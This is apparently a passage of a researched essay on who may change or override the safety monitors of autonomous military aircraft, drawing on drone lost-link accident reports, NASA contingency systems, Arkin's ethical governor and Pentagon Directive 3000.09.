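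A software supplier exercises its power mostly between flights, through updates. Halldale's *Air Force Awards Contract for Autonomous Aircraft Software* reports that Shield AI won a production contract for Hivemind in 2026 that lets the Air Force upgrade the software independently of the aircraft. Open Arsenal advertises the ability to send new behaviours to the entire uncrewed fleet at once. Engineers could use this to correct a dangerous behaviour across the fleet, but a faulty update would spread just as quickly, and a ground operator who could only assign tasks might have no way to undo it. *Air Force Publishes Open Architecture Standards for Mission Systems, Autonomy* (Smith, 2026) reports that the Air Force made A-GRA public in July partly to attract more suppliers. Having more suppliers would make it more important to settle who approves each update.

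The ground operator and the fighter pilot could also give conflicting orders. Suppose the F-22 pilot sends a CCA after an enemy aircraft, while the ground operator, who can see that the CCA is short of fuel, orders it home. If the software obeys the latest order, the CCA may turn back and forth as each person repeats theirs. The Air Force could give one person priority, or let the pilot choose the task while the ground operator keeps the power to end it. Its statement that "a human operator" always has command doesn't specify whose order takes priority.

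### The Georgia Tech study of a person supervising an automated pilot

Even an operator with every necessary control has to notice a problem in time to act. *Towards Safe Collaboration Between Autonomous Pilots and Human Crews*, by Agbeyibor, Ruia and colleagues, reports a 2024 Georgia Institute of Technology study of a similar situation with 28 volunteers aged 19 to 35. Each volunteer sat in a simulated aircraft cabin and played an intelligence analyst searching a coastline for armed enemy ships among fishing and cargo vessels. An automated pilot flew the aircraft, which took damage whenever it entered the danger zone around an enemy ship.

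The researchers compared two automated pilots. The Waypoint version flew a fixed search pattern, and the participant had to set new waypoints to steer it around danger zones. The Collision Avoidance version planned its own route around the zones and had a blending monitor based on control barrier functions, with one rule for each enemy ship's danger zone. Participants flew with both versions, in an easier scenario and in a harder one with more and faster enemy ships.

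In the easier scenario, the aircraft took almost no damage with either version. In the harder one, damage rose with the Waypoint version, while the monitor usually kept it low. Missions took longer with the monitor, but results varied less between participants. On a combined score for damage and time from 0 to 1, the middle half of participants' scores in the harder scenario spanned 0.163 with the Waypoint version and 0.057 with the monitor. The Waypoint results are also evidence about human intervention, because participants knew they had to steer around the ships and had nothing else to rely on, yet their aircraft still took more damage when they were busy.

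The monitor sometimes failed in the harder scenario. When two danger zones overlapped, or ships closed in from several sides, no command could satisfy every rule. The automated pilot then kept flying towards the danger without warning anyone, and participants who did not notice and reroute it took damage. Agbeyibor and colleagues attribute five unusually high damage scores to these failures. They left another five extreme scores off their graph, so some runs went worse than it shows.

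Participants also seemed to know less about their surroundings when the monitor was helping. In the harder scenario, 70.3% correctly answered a question about the situation with the Waypoint version, but only 44.4% did with Collision Avoidance, a difference of about seven people (19 and 12 correct answers out of 27). The researchers suggest that people relied on the monitor too much or had too many tasks. But the Collision Avoidance question may have been harder. It required participants to identify the emptiest quarter of the search area, whereas with the Waypoint version they had to say how many red targets had appeared and could be wrong by one.

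The eye-tracking results do not have this problem. Participants looked at the control station about as much with either version, and more in the harder scenario, but some still missed the failures. An operator can watch the right screen and still not realise that the aircraft needs help, and a system that checks only where operators are looking would not detect this.

### Whether a remote operator can intervene in time

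Agbeyibor and colleagues did not measure how long participants took to intervene or report how many successfully rerouted the aircraft after the monitor failed. The participants were not trained military operators, which probably made the results worse. But they sat in the simulated aircraft, and it responded to their commands without delay, an advantage that a remote operator lacks. The simulator's flight dynamics were also unrealistic. The study therefore cannot provide a failure rate for CCA operators, but it shows that people can miss a silent failure when a usually reliable monitor has left them free to concentrate on something else.

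In the earlier example, an aircraft flying at 200 metres per second is 2 km from a geofence and needs 1,050 metres to turn at 4 g. That would leave a CCA operator 950 metres, or about 4.8 seconds, to respond. If the operator needs three seconds to notice the problem and decide, one second to enter a command and one second for the command to arrive, the aircraft will have flown 1,000 metres and will cross the fence by 50 metres. If the fence is 5 km away, the operator has almost 20 seconds, which is enough for someone paying attention but may not be for someone studying another display.

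A remote operator is therefore a poor substitute for a monitor when only seconds remain. Operators are better placed to make changes that can wait, such as sending the aircraft elsewhere or moving a fence before the aircraft gets close. To support this, the monitor has to warn the operator when its rules begin to conflict, while there is still time to relax one, and it needs a default action in case nobody responds. The Georgia Tech monitor had neither the warning nor the default. A designer could have given its less important rules some slack, as McQuinn and colleagues did for their satellite, or had the aircraft turn back towards open water.

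The October flight was an easy case for supervision because the F-22 pilot directed only one aircraft. Shield AI's production contract covers groups of aircraft that cooperate under human supervision to reduce the operator's workload. The software may do that on an ordinary flight. But if an enemy attack or a bad update causes trouble for four aircraft at once, a supervisor who needs five seconds for each will take 15 seconds to reach the last one. A fighter pilot would also have to fly his own jet during that time.

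## Lost links: rules that can no longer be changed

When an uncrewed aircraft loses its radio link, its operator can no longer correct it, and it flies on under the rules and plans it already has. Military crews therefore load a contingency plan in advance. The best public evidence about these plans comes from accident reports on the MQ-9 Reaper and the older MQ-1 Predator, armed American drones flown by crews in ground stations. The reports describe conventional control and no learned controller, but an aircraft with a learned controller would depend on its link in the same way.

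### What happens when the link fails

An MQ-9's uplink carries the crew's commands to the aircraft, and its downlink brings back video and flight data. According to the U.S. Air Force's *Abbreviated Aircraft Accident Investigation, MQ-9A, T/N 12-4175*, which covers a crash on 6 May 2017, the aircraft starts its contingency plan only when it loses the uplink. A crew that has lost just the downlink can still send commands but can't see how the aircraft responds.

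A lost link usually unfolds in four steps:

1. **Detection.** The ground station alerts the crew. In an MQ-9 accident described by the U.S. Air Force, the uplink dropped three seconds after touchdown, and the crew heard a loud beep and saw a red warning.
2. **Waiting.** Links often flicker, so someone has to decide how long to wait before treating one as lost. The Air Force's public MQ-9 manual gives no figure. In the 2017 crash, the crew lost the downlink, waited up to a minute and then switched off the uplink themselves, as their emergency procedure required, so that the aircraft would start its plan.
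3. **The contingency plan.** The aircraft flies to an entry waypoint and then through the remaining waypoints, which usually lead back towards base. A waypoint can include an altitude and instructions such as turning a transmitter on or off. For the landing roll, when flying a route makes no sense, the MQ-9 has separate logic that sets the engine automatically.
4. **Reconnection.** The crew try other antenna settings, a second ground station or a satellite link, and ask radar controllers and nearby aircraft to look for the drone.

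A crew may never regain a lost link. On 4 September 2017, an MQ-1B was about 16 hours into a combat support mission at 13,000 feet when its link failed within a minute of a new crew sitting down. Radar controllers and a fighter searched around its last position and along its planned route but did not find it. Investigators could not explain the failure, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Abbreviated Aircraft Accident Investigation Board Report, MQ-1B, T/N 05-03143*, and nobody had found the wreckage when the investigation ended almost a year later.

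### Who writes the contingency plan

The Air Force calls the lost-link plan an "emergency mission", and according to the MQ-1B report, the mission pilot enters it. The U.S. Air Force's *MQ-9—Operations Procedures* (2023) makes the pilot in command ultimately responsible for mission planning, although other aircrew may prepare the plan. Each unit also writes local procedures, which can include the initial lost-link altitude, and its operations group commander approves them.

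Pilots can change the plan while the link works, and the manual often requires them to. They must check the plan's status at least once an hour and reroute it around bad weather, threats, terrain and restricted airspace. On the way home, they must delete waypoints as the aircraft passes them. At or below 5,000 feet above the ground, they must continuously update the plan and its starting point.

The possibility of a lost link also restricts how the crew fly while the link is working. At low altitude, an MQ-9 must stay at least one nautical mile from any terrain that rises to within 1,000 feet of its own height. Crews must assume the link may fail at the worst moment, so they add room for the wind and for the turn the aircraft would then make. They don't need the extra room on a planned route with an up-to-date contingency plan, because the aircraft would continue along the route if the link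 failed.

All of this concerns where the aircraft goes, and the manual describes no general way to edit a monitor's limits. The closest thing to a monitor in the manual is the MQ-9's stall protection. Crews of heavily loaded aircraft must keep it on "to the maximum extent possible", which implies that they can turn it off.

### The plan that never reached the aircraft

Before the May 2017 crash, a mission crew flying the MQ-9 by satellite handed it over to a landing crew near the airfield, who had to replace the mission crew's contingency plan with their own. The landing crew had a suitable plan saved in their ground station, but the aircraft was still carrying an old one.

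| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 20:03 | The landing crew take control. |
| 20:04 | The pilot tries to send the new plan. The aircraft never receives it. |
| 20:05 | The pilot begins shutting down the satellite link, which the mission crew no longer need. |
| 20:20 | The pilot changes the plan's entry waypoint and calls it "good", but does not send the change. |
| 20:25 | Interference from another MQ-9 on the ground blocks the downlink. |
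| 20:26 | The crew have cut the uplink, and the aircraft starts the mission crew's plan. |
| 22:38 | The aircraft runs out of fuel and crashes. |

The pilot had good reason to think that the first attempt had worked. The only confirmation was a brief message on his display that the plan was transmitting. He remembered seeing it, and a recording confirmed that it had appeared. But the message did not prove that the aircraft had received anything. A display that read back the plan stored on the aircraft would have exposed the error while there were still 20 minutes to correct it.

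The old plan's early waypoints then switched off the transmitters that the landing crew needed for their downlink, as was standard practice over the mission area. The mission crew had also left in waypoints that the aircraft had already passed, so it turned round and flew back towards the mission area without enough fuel to return. The landing crew tried different antenna settings, a second ground station and sending commands blind. A mission crew in another ground station could not help, because the satellite modem could not be switched back on until the uplink was restored.

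U.S. Air Force investigators named the interference and the failure to send the new plan as the causes. The aircraft, worth about $10.3 million, followed its instructions throughout. Deleting the old waypoints, as the 2023 manual requires, would have prevented the long flight back, although the crew might still have had trouble reconnecting.

### What freezes with the link

If people can change a monitor's rule set only over the link, the last version the aircraft received stays in force when the link is lost.

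| Situation when the link fails | Consequence |
|---|---|
| Airspace has closed, but the new geofence hasn't reached the aircraft. | The aircraft may fly into the closed area. |
| An operator has relaxed a limit for a few minutes. | The limit stays relaxed. |
| An operator has switched the monitor off. | It stays off. |
| A latched monitor is waiting for a person to release it. | The backup controller stays in command. |
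| Only half of a change has arrived. | The aircraft may have the closer geofence without the higher load limit it needs to turn in time. |

These consequences follow from the design, and designers can program exceptions. The MQ-9's stall protection shows why they should. If the crew turned it off before the link failed, the aircraft may fly its entire contingency plan without it. The U.S. Air Force manual does not specify whether the protection comes back on.

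A momentary loss of link can also change a setting. According to the same manual, it can switch the MQ-9's laser from its more restrictive training mode to its operational designator before the link returns. Crews practising attacks have to watch for this and make the laser safe if it happens.

A link that comes back in only one direction can be worse than one that stays down. In March 2016, an MQ-1B crew switched to a second control position after the first locked up. They believed both links had failed and the aircraft was flying its contingency plan. According to the U.S. Air Force, the command link had returned, with the throttle at the second position set to idle. Nobody had consciously chosen that setting, and without a downlink, the crew could not see what the aircraft was doing.

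### Jamming as a cause

The Air Force's own equipment accidentally caused the interference in May 2017, which suggests that an enemy could cause it deliberately. The procedure for a lost downlink might even help the enemy, who would only have to jam the downlink for the crew to turn off the uplink themselves. The 2016 accident shows that keeping the uplink on is not obviously better.

Jamming also lets an enemy choose when the rules freeze. For example, an operator might widen a geofence to let an aircraft pursue a target. If the enemy then jams the link, the operator can't restore the old fence when the pursuit ends. The enemy might not know that the fence had changed, but could still guess that a pursuit is a bad moment for the aircraft to lose contact.

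Army Recognition reports that the Air Force is improving the MQ-9's communications for electronically contested areas. That should make lost links rarer, but designers still have to decide what the aircraft does when it loses its link.

### The Fire Scout near Washington

On 2 August 2010, an MQ-8B Fire Scout, an uncrewed Navy helicopter, took off on a test flight from Naval Air Station Patuxent River in Maryland. FlightGlobal reports that operators lost contact about 75 minutes later. The helicopter was supposed to return to the airfield and land, but "that did not happen as planned", a Navy commander said in AVweb's *Helicopter Drone Busts Washington Airspace*.

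The helicopter flew towards the capital instead. The Register's *ROBOT KILL-CHOPPER GOES ROGUE above Washington DC!* (2010) quotes Navy Captain Tim Dunigan as saying that it went 23 miles north-northwest into restricted airspace. FlightGlobal gives the same distance as 20 nautical miles. In CBS News's *Unmanned Aircraft Flies into Restricted Airspace*, a Navy spokesman said the helicopter was about 40 miles from Washington.

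The operators regained control by moving to another ground station. This took about 30 minutes according to IEEE Spectrum, citing the New York Times, or about 20 according to Defense Update's *Runaway FireScout Roams over Washington* (2010), citing CNN. The incident alerted the North American air defence command, and according to IEEE Spectrum's headline, fighters nearly took off to intercept the helicopter.

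The Navy blamed a software anomaly that let the helicopter depart from its programmed behaviour. The Register reports that an operator's action also contributed, but doesn't describe the action. The Navy then restricted how crews could operate the Fire Scout and updated its software. FlightGlobal (2010) reports that the Fire Scout flew again on 10 October.

This failure differed from the MQ-9's in 2017 because the Fire Scout's plan to return and land was good, but the software that should have carried it out was faulty. Updating the plan would not have helped. A second ground station saved the situation, and an independent monitor might also have helped if it had forced the helicopter down or turned it back at the edge of the test area.

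### The Reaper shot down over Afghanistan

On 13 September 2009, the crew of an MQ-9 Reaper lost "positive control" of the aircraft during a combat mission over Afghanistan. Harwood, in *USAF Shoots Down Out-of-Control Reaper Over Northern Afghanistan*, defines this as the ability to connect to the aircraft and send it control inputs. The Reaper stayed on a course that would have taken it out of Afghan airspace. According to U.S. Air Forces Central's *Reaper Crashes in Afghanistan* (2009), a crewed Air Force aircraft then "took proactive measures to down" it over a remote area in the north. The Reaper hit a mountainside at about 5:30 a.m. Kabul time. There were no reports of civilian injuries or damage to civilian property.

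After repeated attempts to regain control of the armed Reaper failed, an F-15E fighter took off from Bagram Airfield and shot it down with a missile before it could enter Tajikistan. The official statement does not name the attacking aircraft or its weapon. Air & Space Forces Magazine takes both details from a New York Times report on Pentagon documents released by WikiLeaks.

These accounts don't establish the cause. An Air Force spokesman declined to speculate, and the U.S. Air Force's *Reaper crashes in Afghanistan* says only that a board would investigate. The Reaper may have failed to follow its contingency plan, as the Fire Scout did, or followed a bad one. The 2017 MQ-9 also looked like a runaway to the people watching it fly away from the airfield.

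Without a link, the only way left to control the aircraft was to shoot it down, which required a fighter within reach and somewhere safe for the wreckage to fall.

### NASA's "moral compass"

Designers can reduce the need for a link by letting the aircraft change its own behaviour under conditions that people set before the flight. Hook and Skoog describe one such design, NASA's Expandable Variable-Autonomy Architecture, in *Leveraging ASTM Industry Standard F3269-17*. The architecture grew out of the research that produced Auto GCAS, and they report that ASTM set up the working group for its runtime-assurance standard to capture the concept.

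The architecture has separate monitors for collision with the ground, collision with another aircraft, breach of a geofence and the need for a forced landing. Hook and Skoog prefer this to a "mother of all" monitor because simple programs are easier to verify, and several of them can be more robust than a single complex one. But two monitors may require different manoeuvres at the same moment, so the aircraft needs a way to choose between them.

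NASA uses the term "moral compass" for the component that chooses between the monitors' requests. Each monitor sends it a requested manoeuvre and a rating of the consequences, and it selects the request with the highest rating. Its rules determine when safety should come before the mission, and when protecting human life should come before saving the aircraft. Suppose a drone's engine fails beside a village. The mission no longer matters, and a road through the village might be the best place to land the drone intact. The moral compass should still choose an empty field, even if landing there wrecks the drone.

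A second switch lets the safety monitors keep working under emergency conditions, with less certainty than usual, when sensors or other inputs become unreliable. This could matter to an aircraft without a link, because the F-16's approach of staying passive after a subsystem failure depends on a pilot flying the aircraft. NASA planned the system for a small aircraft with a wingspan of under 15 feet and an endurance of 12 hours. Hook and Skoog's slides describe the design but give no test results.

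During flight, the moral compass can change which rule takes priority, but the designers decided beforehand how that rule is selected. It therefore works without a link and gives nobody in the mission new authority over the rules.

### Onboard contingency selection

A related NASA project tested automatic responses to hazards on a modified eight-rotor drone. *Design and Testing of an Approach to Automated In-Flight Safety Risk Management*, by Ancel, Young and colleagues, describes a system that runs independently of the commercial autopilot and can command it to change mode. The system reads many of its thresholds from a mission file, and the operator sets the order of priority in advance.

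Ancel, Moore and colleagues, in *Testing a Run-Time Assurance Framework Coupled with Integrated Risk Mitigation Capabilities*, used these priorities:

| Hazard | Response | Priority |
|---|---|---|
| Failing navigation or a low battery | Land immediately | 1 |
| Lost link to the pilot | Fly to an assigned landing point | 2 |
| Obstacle closer than 50 feet | Hover | 3 |

If several hazards occur together, the drone carries out the response with the highest priority. A drone hovering near a building when its link fails therefore heads for its landing point. If the battery then has less than 200 seconds of flight time left, the drone lands where it is.

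Some responses also depend on the risk to people below. The system estimates how likely the drone is to go out of control, where it would fall and how likely it would be to injure or kill someone there. In the earlier version, when the chance of losing control is 20%, the system takes no action over empty ground, sends the drone to a landing site if the chance of a casualty is 50%, and lands it immediately if that chance is 80%. Because the rule already accounts for people below, nobody has to send a new one when the drone reaches a crowd.

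One part of the design is latched, meaning that after a safety manoeuvre the drone may resume its flight plan only with the pilot's permission. The pilot gives permission through a throttle setting sent over the radio link, and so cannot give it if the link is down. The drone responds to a lost link by going to land rather than waiting in the air for permission, which reduces the danger.

In 61 flights between August 2021 and July 2022, the system recorded what it would have done but was not connected to the autopilot. The results gave the researchers enough confidence to let it control the drone in 54 more flights, up to October 2023. They were testing whether the right hazard produced the right change of mode, not how well the autopilot flew afterwards.

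The test conditions were mild. The buildings and crowds existed only in software, and the researchers did not cause real failures in the motors or the autopilot. After each safety manoeuvre, a pilot took control, flew the drone past the hazard and restarted the automatic flight. The tests are good evidence that such a system can select and trigger a prepared response, but weaker evidence that it could handle a long flight with no pilot to help between hazards.

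### Can planners foresee enough?

Onboard changes require planners to anticipate the conditions beforehand. NASA's published priority table contains a difficult case. If a drone that has lost its link comes within 50 feet of a building on the way to its landing point, one monitor triggers a hover command, but the lost-link response has higher priority, so the drone keeps flying. Reversing the order would leave it hovering until its battery runs low, since the pilot can't reach it. The planner could add a detour, but would first have to foresee that both conditions could occur together.

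NASA's answer is to prepare more for consequences than for causes. An immediate landing is a suitable response to a failing battery whether the cause is cold weather, a bad cell or a strong headwind, so a few general responses can cover many surprises without the planner foreseeing each cause. This works best for small drones at low altitude, and Ancel and colleagues had in mind missions of no more than 20 minutes. By contrast, the MQ-1B that disappeared in 2017 had been in the air for 16 hours. A large armed aircraft over hostile territory also can't land wherever it is.

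Rules written before a mission work best for things the aircraft can measure. The MQ-9 that ran out of fuel in 2017 could, in principle, have compared its fuel with the distance left in its plan and skipped the waypoints it had already passed. A planner could have written that rule without knowing about the interference that would trigger it. But no sensor on the aircraft can detect that two governments have agreed on a new no-fly zone, or that friendly troops have moved into a target area, so someone has to tell it. The practical remedy is to keep the aircraft away from places where such changes may have happened, which is partly what a plan to return to base does.

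Preset rules also depend on judgement. Experts at NASA assigned some of the system's probabilities by hand, including those that relate poor satellite reception to a loss of navigation. An error in those probabilities would remain for the whole flight, with or without a communications link.

### Relaxations that expire with the link

As another safeguard, an operator's relaxation of a limit could expire when the link fails. The ground station would renew the relaxation every few seconds, and if the renewals stopped, the monitor would start a countdown and then return to the stricter limit. This safeguard is inferred from the cases, and neither the Air Force nor NASA describes such a procedure. The F/A-18's raised load limit already ends automatically, but the position of the stick triggers it.

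The countdown would stop a one-second dropout from cancelling a relaxation that the aircraft still needs. It would also have to give the aircraft time to return within the old limit. In the earlier example, the geofence has been moved 3 km outwards and the aircraft is 1 km beyond the old line. If the link fails while the aircraft is flying straight out at 200 metres per second, it needs about 17 seconds to turn round at 4 g and another five to cross back over the old line. During the turn it goes up to 2,050 metres beyond that line, which is still inside the relaxed fence. If the old fence returned immediately, the aircraft would be in breach for about 22 seconds. The monitor should therefore start the turn and restore the old fence only once the aircraft is back inside it.

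Letting a rule change expire can be dangerous when one rule depends on another. In the earlier geofence example, if the link failed 2 km from the fence and only the load limit reverted, from 4 g to 2 g, the aircraft would overshoot the fence by about 350 metres. To prevent this, the monitor would have to restore a whole rule set that the designer had verified, and check that the aircraft could survive the switch.

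Tightening limits whenever the link fails would also let an enemy tighten them by jamming, perhaps just as the aircraft needs a hard turn to avoid a missile. If relaxations persist instead, the enemy can prolong them the same way. Neither default suits every limit. A wider geofence or permission to fly close to another aircraft should probably expire, because it endangers other people while nobody can supervise. A higher load limit mainly puts the aircraft itself at risk and could reasonably last until the aircraft has left the threatened area. Permission to use weapons raises different questions, and Pentagon Directive 3000.09 deals with lost communications separately.

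The operator could choose the expiry when relaxing the limit, while the link still works and the reason for the change is fresh. The designer would set a maximum period and a default in case the operator doesn't choose one. The same trigger could also switch an aircraft from a learned controller to conventional software for the flight home, since the operator cannot stop a misbehaving learned controller once the link is lost.

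## Overrides authorised by commanders: battleshort, the ethical governor and Pentagon policy

Battleshort is the military practice of bypassing safety interlocks so that equipment keeps working in combat. An interlock is an automatic switch that cuts power when, for example, someone opens a high-voltage cabinet. MIL-HDBK-454, a Pentagon design handbook for electronic equipment, describes battleshort as a switch for equipment whose shutdown would make the mission fail. In aircraft terms, battleshort disengages a monitor because a commander would rather risk the equipment than lose its function.

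Battleshort can leave some protections on. The US Army's Tactical Quiet Generators have a battleshort switch that keeps the generator running despite faults such as low oil pressure or an overheating engine. According to the Army's operator manuals, the protection against overspeed and short circuits stays on. An overheating engine may supply power for a while before it fails, but an engine that overspeeds can destroy itself quickly, so the crew would gain little by letting it run. Turning battleshort off can cause the same trouble as restoring a flight limit, because the restored protection will presumably stop the engine at once if it is still too hot.

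MIL-HDBK-454 is written for designers rather than crews, and its definition of battleshort doesn't specify who may order it. On a warship the decision naturally falls to the captain, who answers for the ship. NASA borrowed the practice for the first Moon landing in 1969. Flight director Gene Kranz had staff physically block Mission Control's main circuit breakers so they couldn't open during the descent. He later said he would rather have burned up the building than lost power at that moment.

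The definition also does not require a warning or a record, although a crew needs both. Someone who opens a cabinet expecting the interlock to cut the power could be electrocuted, and a technician who inspects the equipment later needs to know how long it ran beyond its limits.

Some overrides bypass an interlock only because it has failed. On a bomb rack, for example, a safety interlock keeps a bomb from falling off by accident. If it stays locked when the crew order a release, an override can open it, provided the buyer asked for the override. This adds little danger because the interlock should already have opened. Battleshort, by contrast, can bypass an interlock that is working correctly and protecting against a real danger.

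### The ethical governor

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, proposed a monitor for the use of weapons in his 2007 report *Governing Lethal Behavior* (abstract in FoAM's *robot ethics*). His design was meant to keep a robot's actions within the laws of war and the rules of engagement, which are a force's own orders about when it may fire. It combined software that suppresses unethical actions with a way to advise operators of their responsibility for using the robot. Arkin argued that such robots could behave more ethically in battle than human soldiers.

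The ethical governor is the part that permits or refuses an attack. As Communications of the ACM describes it, the software determines whether a human has created an obligation to engage the target and whether any active prohibition forbids it. The robot may fire only if there is an obligation and no prohibition applies:

permission to fire = (at least one obligation) and (no active prohibition)

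Suppose a commander has ordered a drone to attack an enemy column, and the rules prohibit attacks near a hospital. The governor permits the attack if the column is on an open road and blocks it if the column is beside the hospital. It also blocks attacks on any column that nobody has ordered the drone to engage, even on an open road. The structure resembles a Simplex architecture in which the backup action is to hold fire.

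Arkin, Ulam and Duncan, in *An Ethical Governor for Constraining Lethal Action in an Autonomous System*, specify at least three pieces of data for each rule: a logical form that the software evaluates, a text description that it uses to explain the rule to an operator, and a status flag that marks the rule as active or inactive. The flag lets planners select the rules of engagement for a particular mission from a larger set, which gives whoever sets it considerable authority. If a planner leaves the prohibition on attacks near hospitals inactive, the governor never applies it and so doesn't warn the operator about violating it.

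### Stopping an attack and permitting one

Arkin's design gives the operator two overrides. In Communications of the ACM, he describes the negative override as a big red "don't shoot" button. The positive override lets the operator authorise an attack that the robot has rejected.

| The governor's decision | If the operator agrees | If the operator overrides it |
|---|---|---|
| Permits the attack | The robot may fire. | Negative override: the robot holds fire. |
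| Refuses the attack | The robot holds fire. | Positive override: the robot may fire. |

A negative override tightens the rules for one attack, and a positive override relaxes them. It makes sense to treat them differently because an attack permitted by mistake cannot be undone. Stopping an attack by mistake may let an enemy escape, which can lead to friendly deaths, but the force can often attack again. The red button that stops an attack should therefore work at once, without requiring the operator to explain.

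For the positive override, a component called the responsibility advisor shows the operator the stored text description of the rule the attack might break. The operator must then accept responsibility in the override interface before the robot may fire. *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems*, by Arkin, Wagner and Duncan, presents the advisor's design and the consequences of letting operators override the governor. A reviewer would learn more from a written reason in addition to this confirmation, and a superior can intervene only if the system reports the override promptly. Both would slow the operator down, so a designer has to decide whether to require the reason before the attack or straight after it.

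The operator's reasons for overriding the governor also matter. If the governor blocked the attack only because there was no obligation to attack, a commander can issue the missing order. If a prohibition is active, the operator may know that the software is wrong about the scene, for example because the supposed hospital is an empty building, or may simply want to break the rule. The software can't distinguish these two cases, which is the best reason for recording what the operator claimed to know.

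The asymmetry between the overrides is less clear for flight limits, because tightening a limit isn't always the cautious choice. An aircraft has to keep flying while people decide what to do, whereas a weapon can always hold fire.

### What Arkin's group built, and the objections

Arkin and colleagues demonstrated a prototype of the governor in simulation. In one scenario, a drone finds enemy fighters gathered in a cemetery, as American forces in Afghanistan did in 2006, and the governor blocks an attack because of the location. They also built a preliminary version of the responsibility advisor's pre-mission part, in which an operator authorises the mission. They did not build the override interface, so the prototype does not show how operators would use a positive override under fire.

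In *An Ethical Adaptor* (2009), Arkin and Patrick Ulam made the robot's restrictions tighten automatically. If an attack does more damage than the software predicted, a number representing guilt rises. As this number passes set thresholds, the robot loses access to its more destructive weapons for the rest of the mission. People can review the attack afterwards and decide whether to restore access. The restrictions limit the harm from a bad prediction, but an enemy who understood the rule might try to provoke such damage to disarm the robot.

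Noel Sharkey, a British roboticist, objected that machines can't reliably tell civilians from combatants or judge whether the expected harm to civilians is proportionate to the military advantage. A correct rule doesn't help if its inputs are wrong, as the Airbus crews found when their flight-envelope protection acted on false readings. Arkin answered that a robot need only do better than human soldiers, who also make mistakes and commit crimes. The simulation can't settle this disagreement, because it can test whether software obeys a rule about cemeteries but not whether a camera recognises a cemetery through dust.

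The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in *Killer Robots* (2007) that no one could fairly be blamed for a war crime by a truly autonomous weapon. The responsibility advisor partly meets this objection, because an identifiable person authorises the mission and accepts responsibility for any override. But that person may not understand the software well enough to predict what it will do, and ticking a confirmation box doesn't improve their understanding. More generally, Hobbs and Li reject the idea of an ethical machine because they think it is unrealistic to expect software to be ethical. They would rather design systems that people can use ethically.

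### Directive 3000.09 and its pending revision

The Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, including those on crewed or remotely operated aircraft, but not unarmed aircraft. An autonomous weapon, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human action. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only the targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected.

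The directive may soon be revised. President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) on 5 June 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026). The memorandum ordered an update of the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and annual reviews after that. The update was still pending in late July, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a revision since then, so the January 2023 edition remains the latest public text.

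That edition requires weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Just Security notes that this phrase has no agreed definition, and that the US mission to the United Nations described it in 2016 as deliberately vague because the right level depends on the circumstances. A more specific rule requires a weapon to complete its attack within a period and an area consistent with what the commander and the operator intended. If it can't, it must end the attack or get further instructions from the operator. The directive does not specify whose intentions count if the two disagree.

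### Activating, deactivating and changing functions

The directive requires controls that show trained operators the system's status and give them clear procedures to "activate and deactivate system functions". The monitor and the learned controller it restricts are both arguably system functions, so the wording could cover an off switch for either, although the two switches have opposite effects. The Pentagon's ethical principles, which the directive repeats, are clearer. They call for the ability to disengage or deactivate systems that show unintended behaviour, which would normally mean the learned controller.

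The directive gives commanders less freedom. It tells combatant commanders, the senior officers who run US operations in a region or a field such as space, to use these weapons consistently with their design, testing and certification. A commander who ordered a crew to relax a limit beyond the tested range would appear to break that rule, even if the cockpit had a control for it.

Some limits depend partly on procedure. According to Just Security, Anduril's Altius drones could plausibly count as autonomous weapons, but their design and standard operating procedure reportedly leave the final decision to an operator. A commander could set aside the procedural part by radio, but if an autonomous mode needs senior approval, the directive forbids commanders to use a weapon in that mode without it. A rule in the monitor would be harder to relax on impulse because someone would have to change a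 setting or the software.

The directive treats software changes as a matter for testers. After a weapon's initial operational tests, further changes must be checked to ensure that critical safety features still work. Testing officials can demand more tests for each new operating state, or status the system can be in, and a new way of moving between states may require them to retest the whole system. The four monitor settings described earlier allow twelve possible switches from one setting to another. Adding a fifth setting creates eight more, so even a small addition can require a lot of testing.

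However, before the military fields an autonomous weapon that needs senior approval, officials must verify that engineers can reprogram it fast enough to correct unintended behaviour. The directive sets no time limit, and the testing rules make a correction during a flight unlikely unless engineers prepared it beforehand.

Three senior officials must approve such a weapon before development and again before it enters service. In cases of urgent military need, only the Deputy Secretary of Defense may waive these reviews, at the request of one of the reviewing officials. Human Rights Watch (2023) asked the US government to limit the use of waivers and make the reviews transparent. A waiver removes a review of the weapon but does not give a field commander general power to change the weapon's limits.

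### Unauthorised interference and lost communications

Directive 3000.09 requires protection against tampering and cyberattacks in proportion to the harm that outsiders could cause. For a monitor, this means the aircraft has to check who sent a new rule set as well as whether it can survive the change, because an enemy could send a geofence that the aircraft can stay within safely.

NSPM-11 directs national security agencies to ensure that no company or adversary can disable a military AI system, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. According to Crowell & Moring, the memorandum also orders agencies to end contracts with AI companies that want to limit how the government uses their products. In February 2026, Anthropic and the Pentagon clashed over issues including the use of the company's Claude model in fully autonomous weapons.

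The rule is meant to stop a supplier from leaving a pilot defenceless with a hidden off switch. But it also means that a supplier that discovers a dangerous fault during a mission can't correct it without official approval, so someone in the military needs to be on duty to give it. The memorandum does not appear to remove limits that the government accepted when it approved an aircraft, such as a maximum load.

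Under the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), the directive's previous edition, a semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed platform that lost communications could attack only targets that an authorised operator had already selected. The 2023 edition does not state this rule, although its definition of a failure includes degraded communications and jamming.

The rest of the 2023 text leads to much the same result for semi-autonomous weapons. By definition, they attack only targets an operator has selected, even after losing the link. A drone that started choosing its own targets when its link failed would be an autonomous weapon and would normally need senior approval. If an attack can no longer stay within the intended time and area, the weapon must end the attack or get further input from the operator, which is impossible without a link. An autonomous weapon with the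 necessary approval may continue if its attack still fits the commander's and operator's intentions. The directive doesn't specify whether a limit that an operator relaxed earlier should return to its old value.

### Oversight in practice

These rules depend on people who have time to apply them. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes an October 2026 review by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. The office surveyed ten officials, each working on a different military AI project. Six said their teams had identified risks in operational use, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously watch how their project performed after deployment.

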